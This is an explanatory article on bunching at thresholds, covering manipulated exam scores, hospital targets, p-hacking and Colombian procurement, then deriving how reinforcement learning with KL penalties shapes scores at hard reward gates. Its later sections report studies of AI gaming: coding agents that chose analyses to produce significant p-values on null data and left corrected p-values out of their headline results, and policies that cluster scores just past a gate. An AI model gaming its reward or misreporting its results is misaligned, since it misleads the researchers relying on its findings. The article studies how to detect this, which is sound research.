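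Dee and colleagues also used the marking rules, rather than judging by eye, to choose the range of scores that might have been manipulated. Teachers had to re-mark any mathematics or science exam that scored between 60 and 64, so the researchers treated those scores as open to manipulation in every subject. The upper end of the range depended on the exam. In English, one extra mark for an essay could raise a final score from 63 to 67, so some of the excess scores were slightly above the cutoff. The missing mass below each cutoff was about as large as the excess mass above it. The researchers estimate that teachers raised about 44% of the scores that would have fallen just short, or about 6% of all exams.

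In 2011 the state told schools to stop re-marking exams that students had narrowly failed, and manipulation fell by about 80%. It disappeared in 2012, when teachers from other schools took over the marking. School ratings and teachers' bonuses didn't explain the manipulation well, and Dee and colleagues conclude that many teachers wanted to help their students.

When teachers inflated a student's score, it made the student about 17 percentage points more likely to graduate, but about 10 points less likely to take the courses and exams for an advanced diploma. If they had failed, some of these students would have had to go over the basic material again, which they needed for the harder courses.

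### Waiting times in English hospitals

England's public hospitals had a target to admit, transfer or discharge emergency patients within four hours of arrival, and departures from the emergency department spiked just before the four-hour mark. A manager who saw only that spike might reasonably suspect that staff were altering the recorded times, or moving patients to another ward just to meet the target.

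In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (2018), Jonathan Gruber, Thomas Hoe and George Stoye used bunching methods to estimate how long patients would have waited without the target, and also examined patients' treatment and survival. They found that the target shortened affected patients' waits by about 20 minutes and reduced their mortality by about 14%. Doctors also treated patients more intensively and admitted more of them to hospital, which was expensive and may have been partly a way to meet the target. But the researchers attribute the fall in deaths mainly to shorter waits rather than extra admissions.

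The four-hour target distorted some medical decisions but still appears to have saved lives. If clerks had written "3 hours 59 minutes" for patients who waited longer, the histogram could have had the same spike without anyone getting better care. To tell gaming from improvement, researchers need an outcome that the people under pressure can't easily manipulate, such as deaths.

### Statistical significance

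Many journals prefer results with a p-value below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if there were no real effect, so smaller values look more convincing. This preference creates something like a notch for researchers, who can often analyse the same data in several defensible ways.

Abel Brodeur and colleagues (2016), in *Star Wars: The Empirics Strike Back*, collected about 50,000 tests from three leading economics journals. They found too few p-values between 0.10 and 0.25 and too many just below 0.05. The journals' preference for significant results could explain some of the shortage, just as missing records can create a jump without sorting. But it couldn't explain the whole pattern, and they concluded that researchers had chosen analyses that gave significant results. They estimated that this accounts for 10% to 20% of the barely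 significant tests.

Graham Elliott, Nikolay Kudrin and Kaspar Wüthrich (2022), in *Detecting p-Hacking*, derive a check that doesn't require estimating how p-values would be distributed without p-hacking. If researchers don't choose their analyses by the results, the density of p-values should never rise as the p-value increases, for a wide range of tests. A hump just below 0.05 breaks this rule. The check can still miss p-hacking, because some ways of selecting results leave the density falling throughout.

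### Public purchases in Colombia

Colombian public bodies can make low-value purchases through a five-day invitation, after which the lowest price wins. Larger purchases require a stricter procedure, and the largest generally require an open tender. Staff estimate the value of a purchase before they choose the procedure, so they can avoid a stricter one by estimating a value just below its cutoff.

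The cutoffs depend on the buyer's annual budget and on the minimum wage, which changes every January. In 2024, buyers with the smallest budgets could use the small-purchase procedure for contracts up to 36.4 million pesos and avoid an open tender for contracts up to 364 million. In 2025, those limits rose to 39.9 million and 398.6 million. Buyers with larger budgets had higher limits.

Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026), in *Discretion at the Margin*, matched 512,237 competitive purchases from 2015 to 2026 to the buyer's own cutoffs. They estimate that there were 49,631 more purchases than expected just below the small-purchase cutoff, or 86% of all purchases within 5% below it. Just below the tender cutoff, there were 3,157 more than expected, or 63% of purchases in the same range. The standard error of the first estimate is 2,076 if the bootstrap resamples buyers and 10,052 if it resamples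 whole budget groups and years. Even with the larger standard error, there is no serious doubt that buyers responded to the cutoff.

The cutoffs moved, which helps to distinguish this response from a preference for round numbers. The researchers found no bunching at the previous year's cutoff. Buyers also bunched at the cutoff for their own budget group, but not at those for other groups.

Buyers with larger budgets also provide a counterfactual, since they have no reason to bunch at a cutoff for small buyers. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño took the larger buyers' purchases from the same year, adjusted for the difference in size between the two groups, and compared the distributions. For the two lowest budget groups, this gave an excess of 41,165 at the small-purchase cutoff, while a fitted polynomial gave 34,223. The polynomial estimate was about a sixth lower, which indicates how much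 a standard estimate can depend on the fitted curve.

Economists also use placebo cutoffs, applying the same estimator to people or purchases that the rule doesn't affect. Any excess there must have a cause other than the rule. The table gives the excess as a multiple of the number of purchases expected in one bin, whose width is 1% of the cutoff.

| Purchases | Small-purchase cutoff | Tender cutoff |
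|---|---|---|
| All competitive procedures | 30.8 | 8.4 |
| Consulting | 26.2 | −0.3 |
| Reverse auctions and consulting contests | – | 1.0 |
| Direct contracts | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Bodies with their own purchasing rules | 0.8 | 1.2 |

Consulting contracts provide the most convincing placebo test. Buyers must award large ones through a special contest regardless of value, so the tender cutoff doesn't affect these contracts, and they don't bunch there. But the small-purchase procedure covers low-value consulting contracts, which bunch heavily at its cutoff.

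The other placebos show a small excess, mostly at exactly the cutoff. Staff may set budgets at the legal limit because it is a convenient figure, and some bodies with their own rules have copied the national cutoffs. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño conclude that these practices could explain about a tenth of the main estimates.

The excess purchases just below the tender cutoff probably came mostly from just above it. Between that cutoff and 1.5 times its value, the number of missing purchases was about 80% of the excess. At the small-purchase cutoff, the figure was only 31%. Some buyers may have split a large purchase into several small ones, but the researchers found only slight evidence of this. Others may have switched from direct contracts, or from another route that the data didn't include. The usual assumption that the excess below a cutoff equals the number missing above it would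 have been wrong here.

The bunched purchases at the tender cutoff attracted an average of 3.5 bidders, compared with 7.0 for purchases just above it. Their winning bids were 4.6% below the estimated value, compared with 8.7% for purchases above the cutoff. Buyers who bunch may differ from others, so this comparison doesn't prove that avoiding the tender caused the difference. But ordinary purchases of the same value, under the same easier procedure, attracted almost as few bidders, so the procedure probably explains much of the gap. Buyers can also increase a contract's value by up to half after awarding it, and 46% of the bunched contracts ended up above the cutoff.

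Colombian buyers also respond to deadlines. A law bans most direct contracts for about four months before a presidential election. In the two weeks before the ban, direct contracts rose to about three times their usual level, and during the ban they fell by 95%. Small purchases rose by 18% during the ban, so some of the business apparently moved to a procedure that was still allowed. The data cover only four elections, but the rush before the ban happened in all of them.

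### What recurs and what varies

Bunching largely disappeared when a government removed a cutoff or took away people's control over the number, as happened with Pakistan's notches and turnover tax and with New York's exams. In Chile, a 2024 procurement reform abolished a cutoff where purchases had bunched slightly, and Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño found no excess there in 2025 and 2026. Bunching can take longer to form. The jump in the Colombian poverty scores grew for years after officials learned the formula, and Pakistani taxpayers were slow to leave the dominated regions.

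The size of the reward only roughly predicts how many people will bunch. Larger notches in Pakistan did produce more bunching, but most wage earners in dominated regions stayed there, even though earning slightly less would have raised their take-home pay. Teachers in New York raised scores although they had little to gain personally, and Chinese sales teams bunched at kinks that paid no bonus. People's control over the number mattered at least as much as the size of the reward. Self-employed people bunched more than wage earners, and New York teachers raised fewer scores in mathematics and science, where multiple-choice questions left them less room for judgement.

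Political pressure had no consistent effect. The jump in Colombian poverty scores was larger where mayoral elections were more competitive, presumably because each extra vote was worth more to the people in power. In Colombian procurement, municipalities with close elections bunched about as much as those where the mayor had won easily. Elected local governments bunched more than national agencies at the small-purchase cutoff, but a study of Italian procurement found more manipulation by appointed administrators than by elected ones.

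## What score distribution should reinforcement learning produce at a hard threshold?

A taxpayer near a notch chooses between two incomes, whereas training near a hard gate changes the probabilities of all of a policy's possible responses at once. If the developer uses a KL penalty, a standard formula gives the optimal probabilities, and we can use it to predict the histogram of scores.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

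For a given prompt, let π₀(y) be the probability that the reference policy, the model from which training started, gives the response y. Let π(y) be the trained policy's probability. The penalty is β times the KL divergence between them:

KL = Σ π(y) · ln[π(y)/π₀(y)]

If training has doubled a response's probability, that response adds β · ln 2 to the penalty each time the policy gives it, or about 0.07 when β = 0.1.

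Training maximises the expected reward minus the penalty. At the maximum, r(y) − β · ln[π(y)/π₀(y)] must be the same for every response y. If it were higher for one response than for another, moving a little probability to the first would improve the total. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the full derivation with a Lagrange multiplier. The result is

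π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp[r(y)/β]/Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret this as updating a belief. The reference policy is the prior, the reward is the evidence, and β determines how much the evidence counts. With β = 0.1, an extra 0.1 of reward makes a response 2.7 times as likely relative to the others, and an extra 1 makes it about 22,000 times as likely.

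The results for hard gates below are new derivations from this formula rather than published findings, and their numbers come from an invented example.

### A jump without hugging

Take the hard gate at 0.7 again, now with a bonus of b. Since the reward depends only on the score s, the formula also applies to the density of scores. If f₀ is the reference density, the trained policy's density is

f(s) = f₀(s) · exp(b/β)/Z for s ≥ 0.7, and f(s) = f₀(s)/Z for s < 0.7.

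If f₀ is continuous at the cutoff, the density just above the cutoff is exp(b/β) times the density just below it. The density jump is the logarithm of that ratio, so it equals b/β.

For example, suppose the reference scores are normally distributed with mean 0.6 and standard deviation 0.1, b = 1, and β = 0.1. The reference policy passes 16% of the time and the trained policy 99.98% of the time. At the threshold, the trained policy's log density jumps by 10, which means its density rises by a factor of about 22,000.

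The gate multiplies the density at 0.71 and at 0.95 by the same factor, so the distribution of scores among passing responses doesn't change. About 58% of these responses score within 0.05 of the cutoff, both before and after training. A pure gate therefore creates a jump in density at the cutoff but no threshold hugging, the concentration of passing responses just past the cutoff. Korbak and colleagues describe a limiting case, a filter that discards unacceptable responses and leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged.

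A developer may not be able to measure such a large jump. Among 10,000 responses from the trained policy, we would expect about 1,450 to score between 0.70 and 0.71 and 0.07 between 0.69 and 0.70, so the second bin would almost certainly be empty. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) gives 0.04 as a typical β when a program checks the answers, which would make the ratio about 72 billion with b = 1.

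### When higher scores cost something

Now suppose the reward also falls by c for each unit of score. A developer might create such a cost by accident, for example by penalising length when better answers tend to be longer. The reward is b − cs for a pass and −cs for a fail. At the cutoff itself the cost is the same on both sides, so the density jump is still b/β. Above the cutoff, the density is proportional to

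f₀(s) · exp[−c(s − 0.7)/β]

and so falls faster than the reference density. With c = 2 and β = 0.1, it halves relative to the reference density with every 0.035 of score.

The table separates the effects of the gate and the cost.

| Reward | Responses that pass | Passing responses within 0.05 of the cutoff | All responses from 0.70 to 0.75 | Density jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 16% | 58% | 9% | 0 |
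| Gate only | 99.98% | 58% | 58% | 10 |
| Cost only | 0.1% | 83% | 0.1% | 0 |
| Gate and cost | 97% | 83% | 80% | 10 |

On its own, the penalty would lower the average score to 0.4, and only one response in 740 would pass. The gate makes passing responses common without changing how their scores are distributed. Together, the penalty and the gate produce threshold hugging, with 80% of all responses in a narrow band that would otherwise contain almost none.

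The size of the jump therefore depends on the bonus, while how tightly passing scores cluster just above the cutoff depends on the cost. If the reward instead rose by 1 for each unit of score, on top of the bonus, the jump would still be 10, but only 38% of passing responses would be within 0.05 of the cutoff. A large jump doesn't show that the policy is doing the minimum, because a policy with excellent scores can have the same jump.

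The KL penalty also discourages high scores, but only because the reference policy rarely produces them. The reference density already reflects that rarity, so the penalty alone doesn't make scores cluster just above the threshold.

### Many prompts at once

A developer would normally combine scores from many prompts, some much harder than others. For a prompt x with reference density f₀ₓ and constant Zₓ, the trained density at the cutoff is f₀ₓ(0.7)/Zₓ just below and exp(b/β) times as much just above. Adding up over prompts gives

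Σ wₓ · f₀ₓ(0.7)/Zₓ just below, and exp(b/β) · Σ wₓ · f₀ₓ(0.7)/Zₓ just above,

where wₓ is the share of responses from prompt x. The sums cancel, so the pooled density jump is also b/β, however much the prompts differ in difficulty. This requires the same b and β for every prompt, and reference densities that are continuous at 0.7. A judge that likes to give exactly 0.70 would break the second condition.

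A widely used training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), breaks the first. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each one's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. With a pass/fail reward and a pass rate of p, the difference between a pass and a fail after this division is

1/√[p(1 − p)]

which is 2 when half of the responses pass and about 10 when 99% do. The size of the bonus drops out, because doubling it also doubles the standard deviation.

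*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) derives the best policy after each round of GRPO, leaving out the method's usual limit on update size. The density jump is the expression above divided by β, so it changes with the pass rate. With β = 1, an ordinary bonus of 1 would create a jump of 1 on every prompt. Under Mroueh's formula, a prompt with an initial pass rate of 16% settles at about 59%, with a jump of 2.0. A prompt that starts at 50% rises to almost 100%, and its jump keeps growing until it reaches a limit set by a small constant that prevents division by zero.

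If jumps differ between prompts, the pooled density ratio is an average of the separate ratios, weighted by how many responses each prompt still has just below the cutoff. The prompts with the most weight will often be those with the smallest jumps, so the pooled histogram can make the gate's effect on most prompts look too small.

### When the judge is inconsistent

A language model acting as a judge may give the same response 0.68 on one reading and 0.73 on the next. Let q be the response's underlying score, the average it would get over many readings, and suppose each reading adds a normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. The average bonus for the response is then

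b · Φ[(q − 0.7)/σ]

where Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies less than x standard deviations above its mean.

The training objective depends on expected reward, which rises smoothly through 0.7, so the density of underlying scores has no jump there. Recorded scores contain further random error, so their density has no jump either.

Instead, the scores form a hump above the cutoff. A response with an underlying score of 0.70, right at the cutoff, passes only half the time. If the noise has a standard deviation σ of 0.05, a response at 0.76 passes 88% of the time, which is worth some extra effort. The table keeps b = 1, β = 0.1 and c = 2.

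| Standard deviation of the judge's error | Peak of the underlying scores above the cutoff | Readings that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 97% |
| 0.02 | 0.74 | 88% |
| 0.05 | 0.76 | 67% |
| 0.10 | 0.75 | 36% |

The policy's safety margin grows as the judge becomes less reliable, until the judge's errors are so large that an extra 0.01 of score hardly changes the chance of passing. A wide margin is then no longer worthwhile, and more of the responses stay near 0.4, where they would score if there were no threshold.

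A manipulation test at 0.7 would find nothing in the last three rows, just as it would for the students who studied harder for an exam but couldn't choose their exact mark. But a comparison with an ungated model would show that, with an error of 0.02, the gate raised the pass rate from almost zero to 88%.

Scoring error smooths the jump at the threshold only if it varies randomly each time the judge scores the same response. If a judge always gives the same response the same score, its mistakes are a fixed part of the running variable and the jump remains. Scores from a second judge with different mistakes would have a smoother distribution. The second judge would also fail some responses that the first judge passed, because training favours responses that the first judge overrates.

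### One distribution instead of many taxpayers

Taxpayers who bunch at a tax notch would otherwise have had incomes not far above it. A KL penalty depends on how likely each response was under the reference policy, not on how far its score is from the threshold.

In the example with a pure gate, training therefore divides the density at 0.3 and at 0.69 by the same factor, about 3,500. The histogram has no hole next to the cutoff, and the gate affects every part of it. The usual bunching estimator relies on bins that the cutoff doesn't affect. A gated policy may have none, so the counterfactual has to come from another model.

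The Colombian officials who made up answers to the poverty interviews are a closer human parallel, because they too could move scores well past the cutoff with little extra effort.

Prompts resemble taxpayers more than responses do. Each prompt has its own distribution of scores, just as each taxpayer has their own ability, and training may succeed on one prompt and fail on another. The probabilities of all responses to a prompt must sum to 1, so failing responses become rarer whenever passing ones become more common, whereas one taxpayer's choice of income doesn't reduce the number of other taxpayers.

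### The penalty and the elasticity

The closest counterpart to the elasticity is 1/β, since both describe how strongly behaviour responds to a given payoff. But halving β doubles the density jump, while the elasticity must rise about fourfold to double the response to a tax notch.

Economists have to estimate the elasticity, but the developer chooses β and can therefore compare the observed jump with the predicted one. If b is 1 and β is 0.1 but the jump is 5 instead of the predicted 10, the policy behaves as though β were 0.2. Unfinished training or an inconsistent judge could explain the difference.

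One weakness of this comparison is that the training objective hardly depends on the exact size of a large jump. The next table returns to the pure gate and varies the share of responses that fail, leaving the shape of the density on each side of the cutoff unchanged.

| Responses that fail | Density jump | Expected reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 84% (reference policy) | 0 | 0.159 |
| 10% | 3.9 | 0.765 |
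| 1% | 6.3 | 0.813 |
| 0.024% (best policy) | 10 | 0.816 |
| 0 | infinite | 0.816 |

A policy that fails 1% of the time gets within 0.003 of the best possible value, but its density ratio is about 525 instead of 22,000. A policy that never fails is practically as good as the best one, although its density ratio is infinite. These figures follow from an exact identity in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026): a policy's shortfall from the best value equals β times its KL divergence from the best policy. Very rare responses contribute little to that divergence, so correcting their frequency during training barely improves the value.

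We should therefore expect a large jump when β is small and training goes well, but b/β is a poor guide to its exact size. The formula is more useful for moderate jumps, where both sides of the cutoff have enough responses to count.

### Friction in training

Pakistani wage earners often stayed in dominated regions because they didn't know the tax schedule. Similarly, a policy can stay below a cutoff because training never samples a response that passes. If 1% of responses to a prompt would pass and training samples 16, there is an 85% chance that none does. All 16 then earn the same reward, so comparing them doesn't show what to change.

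In an image-labelling experiment in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), training on expected reward made little progress from a low initial pass rate, even with many samples per image. A method that gave more weight to the rare successes kept improving. In other experiments, GRPO drove the pass rates of individual prompts towards either 0 or 1, while the method that favoured rare successes kept a wide range of pass rates. With a hard gate on a judge's score, GRPO might therefore split prompts into two groups. Almost all scores in one group would be above the cutoff, while scores in the other would be distributed much as they were before training.

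The same problem returns when nearly everything passes. At the best policy in the example, 99.6% of groups of 16 would contain no failure, so the last few failures are hard to remove. This is another reason to expect a jump smaller than 10.

Sampling more responses helps only if the reference policy can sometimes pass. *SAGE* (2026) points out that training with a KL penalty multiplies the reference probabilities, so it mostly strengthens responses that were already fairly likely. If the reference policy never scores above 0.7 on a prompt, the formula predicts that the trained policy won't either, however large the bonus. By contrast, a taxpayer can choose an income they have never earned before.

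Mroueh tested the theory by using GRPO to train a half-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems, with β = 0.1. On 1,319 test questions, the average pass rate rose from 21% to 37.5%. With that β, the formula gives a final pass rate near 100% for any question the model initially answered correctly even 1% of the time. Questions the model had never answered correctly hardly improved, as the theory predicts, and they may account for much of the shortfall. Mroueh attributes the remaining gap to sampling and optimisation errors. The theory seems better at predicting which questions will improve than how high their pass rates will rise.

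The penalty may also not work as the developer intended. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) found that an estimate of the KL divergence can be right on average and still push the model in the wrong direction on average, depending on how the training code uses it. With some of these set-ups, training became unstable or collapsed. In those cases, the β in the settings file is little help in predicting the jump.

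### Training without a penalty

Some developers leave out the KL penalty, which makes β zero, so b/β is no longer finite. *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) found that removing the penalty made relatively little difference to a small model's accuracy in mathematics.

Every policy that always passes now earns the same reward, whether it scores 0.70 or 0.95, so the one that training reaches depends on the path it takes. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proves that under certain conditions, training on a pass/fail reward leads to the passing policy with the smallest KL divergence from the starting model. That policy is the starting model with its failing responses removed. In the example, 58% of its responses would be within 0.05 of the cutoff, and there would be no hugging.

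Their experiments partly support this. They trained a small network to label images of handwritten digits and rewarded any answer with the same parity as the digit shown, so each image had five correct answers. Reinforcement learning kept the network closer to the original than training on an arbitrary set of correct labels did. But training directly on the correct distribution closest to the original network made it forget even less of another task than reinforcement learning did. Since forgetting closely followed KL divergence, reinforcement learning probably got near the closest correct policy without quite reaching it.

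*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) instead finds that, in its model, a policy trained without a penalty collapses onto the valid strategies that were most likely at the start. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes collapse to the objective of maximising expected reward, and treats the KL penalty as only counteracting that effect.

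A simple policy with one adjustable number per response shows how both results can be right. If each update multiplies the probability of every passing response by the same factor, their relative probabilities never change, and training ends at the distribution Shenfeld and colleagues predict. An ordinary gradient step changes each number in proportion to the response's current probability. If one passing response has a probability of 10% and another 5%, the first response's number rises twice as much, so the ratio between their probabilities grows. A language model's responses share the same parameters, so real training needn't match either case exactly.

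Collapse could make scores cluster just above the threshold even without a penalty on higher scores. In the example, passing scores are most common just above 0.7. If the likeliest individual responses also score just above 0.7, a policy that collapses onto them will produce this cluster. But scores near 0.7 could be common because many different responses, each unlikely, score about 0.7. The policy might then collapse onto a likelier response that scores 0.9.

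With the multiplying kind of update, stopping training at time t gives a policy proportional to π₀(y) · exp[t · r(y)], which is also the best policy for a KL penalty of β = 1/t. This may partly explain why, according to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), explicit KL penalties often change little compared with stopping training at a chosen KL divergence. Without a penalty, the jump would grow steadily during training. The distribution of passing scores would keep its shape under a pure gate, but if the reward fell slightly for higher scores, passing scores would move steadily closer to the cutoff.

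### Small changes in the reward

Ties between passing responses also make the best policy unstable. Xu (2025) proves in *The Policy Cliff* that if two actions are equally good, an arbitrarily small change in the reward can switch the best policy completely from one to the other.

In the extreme case of a hard gate with no KL penalty, the best policy scores exactly 0.70 every time if the reward falls by just 0.001 per unit of score, and gets the highest possible score every time if the reward rises by 0.001 per unit. A developer who saw every response at 0.70 might therefore suspect strong pressure towards low effort, when a tiny amount would be enough. If the reward instead falls by 2 per unit (c = 2), scoring 0.70 lowers it by 1.4 and earns a bonus of only 1, so the best policy scores as low as possible.

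Xu also proves that rewarding randomness in the policy removes these sudden switches, and suggests that a KL penalty helps by favouring whichever good policy is closest to the original model. If we treat the whole response as a single choice, Xu's argument works for the KL penalty too. When no response's reward changes by more than δ, the share of probability that moves is at most

δ/(2β)

With β = 0.1, a change of 0.01 in the reward can move at most 5% of the probability. In the example with a pure gate, adding a penalty of 0.001 per unit of score would barely change the histogram.

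This guarantee doesn't cover a small change in the cutoff. Raising it from 0.70 to 0.71 removes the whole bonus from every response that scores in between, so δ is 1 and the limit exceeds 100%. About 14% of responses under the pure gate score in that range, compared with about 27% under the gate with a cost of 2. A policy whose scores cluster just above the threshold therefore loses more reward when the developer raises the cutoff slightly, until further training moves its scores up.

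### Cutoffs that move

With a KL penalty and enough training, the best policy depends only on the current reward. If a developer moves the cutoff from 0.70 to 0.75, the jump at 0.70 should disappear and a new one should form at 0.75. Colombian purchases followed this pattern, with no bunching at the previous year's cutoff.

Without a penalty, the density jump at an old cutoff can remain permanently after the cutoff moves. Suppose training uses the multiplying updates with a cutoff of 0.70 until the density jump there is 5, then runs for equally long with a cutoff of 0.75. Scores of 0.69 and 0.71 both fail in the second stage, so training scales their densities by the same factor and the jump between them remains. The final histogram has a jump of 5 at each cutoff. About 99% of the responses score above 0.75, so a developer would need a large sample to notice the older jump.

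If the developer raises the cutoff slightly after every update, each cutoff leaves only a tiny jump in the score distribution. Together these jumps resemble a smooth slope, as if the reward had risen steadily with the score. A test at the final cutoff would then find almost no jump, even though every update used a hard cutoff.

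## What has been observed when AI systems face cutoffs?

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a density test on the scores of a policy trained against a hard gate. The closest result comes from the box-drawing experiment, which had a cutoff at 0.75, but it gave too few numbers to show whether the density jumps there. Developers have also trained models on rules about response length, which a program can count exactly, but they tend to report averages. Coding agents have reported p-values that bunch just below 0.05, but that cutoff came from the task, not from any known training reward.

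### Rules about length

Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. A reasoning model can spend thousands of tokens working through a problem before it answers. This is slow and expensive, so developers often adjust the reward to control length.

Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, trained a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters on computers that contributors around the world supplied. Following an earlier method called L1, they subtracted a multiple of the distance between a response's length and a target:

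reward = task reward − α · |length − target|

The target is a kink, because each extra token raises the reward by α below the target and lowers it by α above.

Suppose α is 0.001, the KL penalty has β = 0.1, and the reference policy's lengths are spread evenly around the target. The formula for the best policy then predicts that the density halves with every 69 tokens from the target, so 63% of responses are within 100 tokens of it. The histogram has a sharp peak, but the density is the same just above the target as just below, so a manipulation test would not detect it. The average length wouldn't reveal the peak either, because a policy that always missed by 1,000 tokens, half the time in each direction, would have the same average. The average distance from the target, which would be 100 tokens here, is more informative.

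In *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization*, Tan, Gao and colleagues (2025) used a reward with a notch at the maximum response length, about 16,000 tokens. A correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one earned 0, but a response over the maximum earned −1. About 10% of responses in early experiments had been abnormally long, usually because the model kept repeating itself, so they added the penalty.

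Shorter correct answers also earned slightly more reward. A correct response one standard deviation longer than average lost 0.16 if all eight responses to the question were correct, and 0.07 if only two were. This smooth penalty applied to correct answers of any length, whereas the notch affected only responses that might reach the limit.

The table shows average response lengths on four mathematics tests for their model with seven billion parameters. Lengths can't be negative, so each average limits how many responses could have been close to the maximum, and the last column gives that limit.

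| Test | Tokens before training | Tokens after training | Trained responses above 15,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 10,670 | 6,580 | at most 44% |
| AIME 2025 | 11,068 | 7,092 | at most 47% |
| AMC 2023 | 5,794 | 3,215 | at most 21% |
| MATH500 | 3,601 | 2,318 | at most 15% |

Most responses were therefore nowhere near the limit, but a smaller crowd just below it is possible.

The averages also don't show how much of the effect came from the notch and how much from the smooth penalty. During training, the average length fell from about 6,500 tokens to 3,600. If 10% of the early responses ran to 16,000 tokens, the others averaged about 5,400, so replacing every runaway response with an ordinary one would have lowered the average by about 1,100 tokens. The other 1,800 tokens of the drop would have to come from other parts of the method. Replacing runaway responses also wouldn't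 cause bunching, because a response that no longer repeats itself can end at any length.

The notch created another problem, because a policy could learn to avoid the penalty by giving short wrong answers to hard questions. Suppose six of the eight responses to a question are too long and the other two are wrong. The average reward is −0.75, so the wrong answers are better than average and GRPO makes them more common. Tan and colleagues prevented this by never letting a wrong answer count as better than average.

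Responses can also pile up at a length limit for a mechanical reason. In *INTELLECT-2*, a response ends when the model produces a stop token or reaches the maximum length. Any response that would have been longer is recorded at exactly the maximum, so a spike there shows how many responses were cut off. To look for bunching, a researcher would count the responses that ended with a stop token shortly before the limit.

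Longer responses took more computing time, so the contributors who ran the model had a reason to cut them short. Jaghouar and colleagues therefore accepted a stop token only if the model had given it a probability above 0.1. A contributor who looked for early places to stop would leave too many stop tokens with probabilities just above this cutoff, much as an employer avoiding a regulation that starts at 15 workers might stop hiring at 14.

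### Coding agents and statistical significance

A coding agent is a language model that can read files, write code and run it. When an agent analyses data for a researcher, a p-value of 0.05 can act as a cutoff for the agent, as it does for human researchers.

Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, tested four agents on data from an invented employment programme. They simulated 100 trials, each with 2,000 participants and nine outcomes measured twice, and set every effect of the programme to zero. They asked the agents for one "compelling, defensible finding". They also told the agents to explain their choice and discuss how exploratory it was.

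This design avoids the main difficulty of bunching estimation because the counterfactual density is known. If there is no effect, p-values from a valid test are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so 5% of them should be below 0.05. GPT-6-Luna reported a p-value below 0.05 for 98% of the datasets, GPT-6.1-Sol for 88%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 for 74% and Claude Opus 5.5 for 54%.

Luna's tests were sound individually. When the researchers ran its chosen analyses on new data with no effects, 4% to 6% gave significant results, close to the 5% expected by chance. The excess came from choosing among analyses after seeing the results. An agent that tested each of the 18 outcomes once and reported the smallest p-value would find something significant about 60% of the time if the outcomes were independent. Reaching 98% would take about 76 independent tests, so Luna presumably also varied which participants it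 included and what it controlled for.

The pattern was similar with data from three published studies, which the researchers altered so that the treatment could have no effect. Luna reported significant results for 97% of 102 datasets, including all 34 based on a study of a workplace wellness programme.

The agents often knew this was a problem. Sol, Sonnet and Opus corrected nearly all of their significant findings for the number of tests they had run, typically more than 300 by their own count. But they never returned the corrected p-value as the headline result, and at most a quarter of the written reports on significant findings gave it in the opening.

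### Where the p-values bunch

P-hacking can produce too many significant results without making p-values bunch just below 0.05. The research-methods blog Data Colada gives an example of two literatures in which p-hacking raises the false-positive rate from 5% to about 30%, but only one shows bunching. Bunching appears only with "slow" p-hacking, in which each new analysis changes the p-value a little.

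Suppose an agent can run 20 independent tests on data with no effects. It might run them all and report the smallest p-value, or it might stop and report the first p-value below 0.05, or the last one if none is below 0.05. Either way, it reports a significant result 64% of the time. The table shows how often the reported p-value falls in three ranges of equal width.

| Rule | 0 to 0.01 | 0.04 to 0.05 | 0.05 to 0.06 |
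|---|---|---|---|
| Report the smallest p-value | 18% | 8% | 7% |
| Stop at the first below 0.05 | 13% | 13% | 0.4% |

If an agent reports the smallest p-value it finds, its results show no jump at 0.05, so a manipulation test would miss it. An agent that stops at the first significant result produces a large jump, but its significant p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 0.05. This resembles the pattern from a policy trained on a pure gate. Results cluster just below 0.05 only if the agent moves in small steps. For example, an agent that changes one control variable at a time might move from 0.061 to 0.054 to 0.048 and stop there.

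Gunsilius and colleagues did find clear bunching just below 0.05 in another experiment. They gave Luna data from David Card and Alan Krueger's 1994 study, which compared employment in fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and Pennsylvania before and after New Jersey raised its minimum wage. They asked Luna for the most statistically compelling finding it could justify. After Luna analysed the full data, they gave fresh copies of the agent about 3,000 random subsets of 150 restaurants each.

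The copies often had to choose between closely related analyses, such as counting all employees or only full-time ones. They picked a given option for measuring employment or controlling for restaurant chain between 2 and 12.6 times as often when it gave the most significant result. Switching between such options often changes the p-value only moderately, so this was probably slow p-hacking, which would explain the bunching.

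The researchers chose how many subsets had a p-value below 0.025 in Luna's original analysis and how many didn't. That could create an artificial jump in the histogram at 0.025, but it is unlikely to explain a cluster at 0.05.

The cutoff wasn't the only influence on these choices. Even when another measure gave a more significant result, the copies used the number of non-managerial workers, counted in full-time equivalents, 39% of the time. Sol judged 98.5% of their analyses methodologically sound, and the figure rose to 99.5% after Opus checked Sol's verdicts, so someone who read a single report would be unlikely to notice the selection, although it is visible across thousands of reports.

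### Replaying an agent

Gunsilius and colleagues also developed a way to detect selection without looking for bunching. It relies on resetting an agent and running it again, which is impossible with a human analyst.

First, the agent analyses the full data and reports a p-value, p. The researcher then draws random subsets of the data and runs the agent's code on each, to separate subsets that give a p-value of p or less from those that give a higher one. Fresh copies of the agent analyse both kinds of subset from the beginning, with the same instructions. If a₁ is the share of copies that choose the original analysis when it looks at least as good as before, and a₀ is the share that choose it when it looks worse, the corrected p-value is

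p · a₁/[p · a₁ + (1 − p) · a₀]

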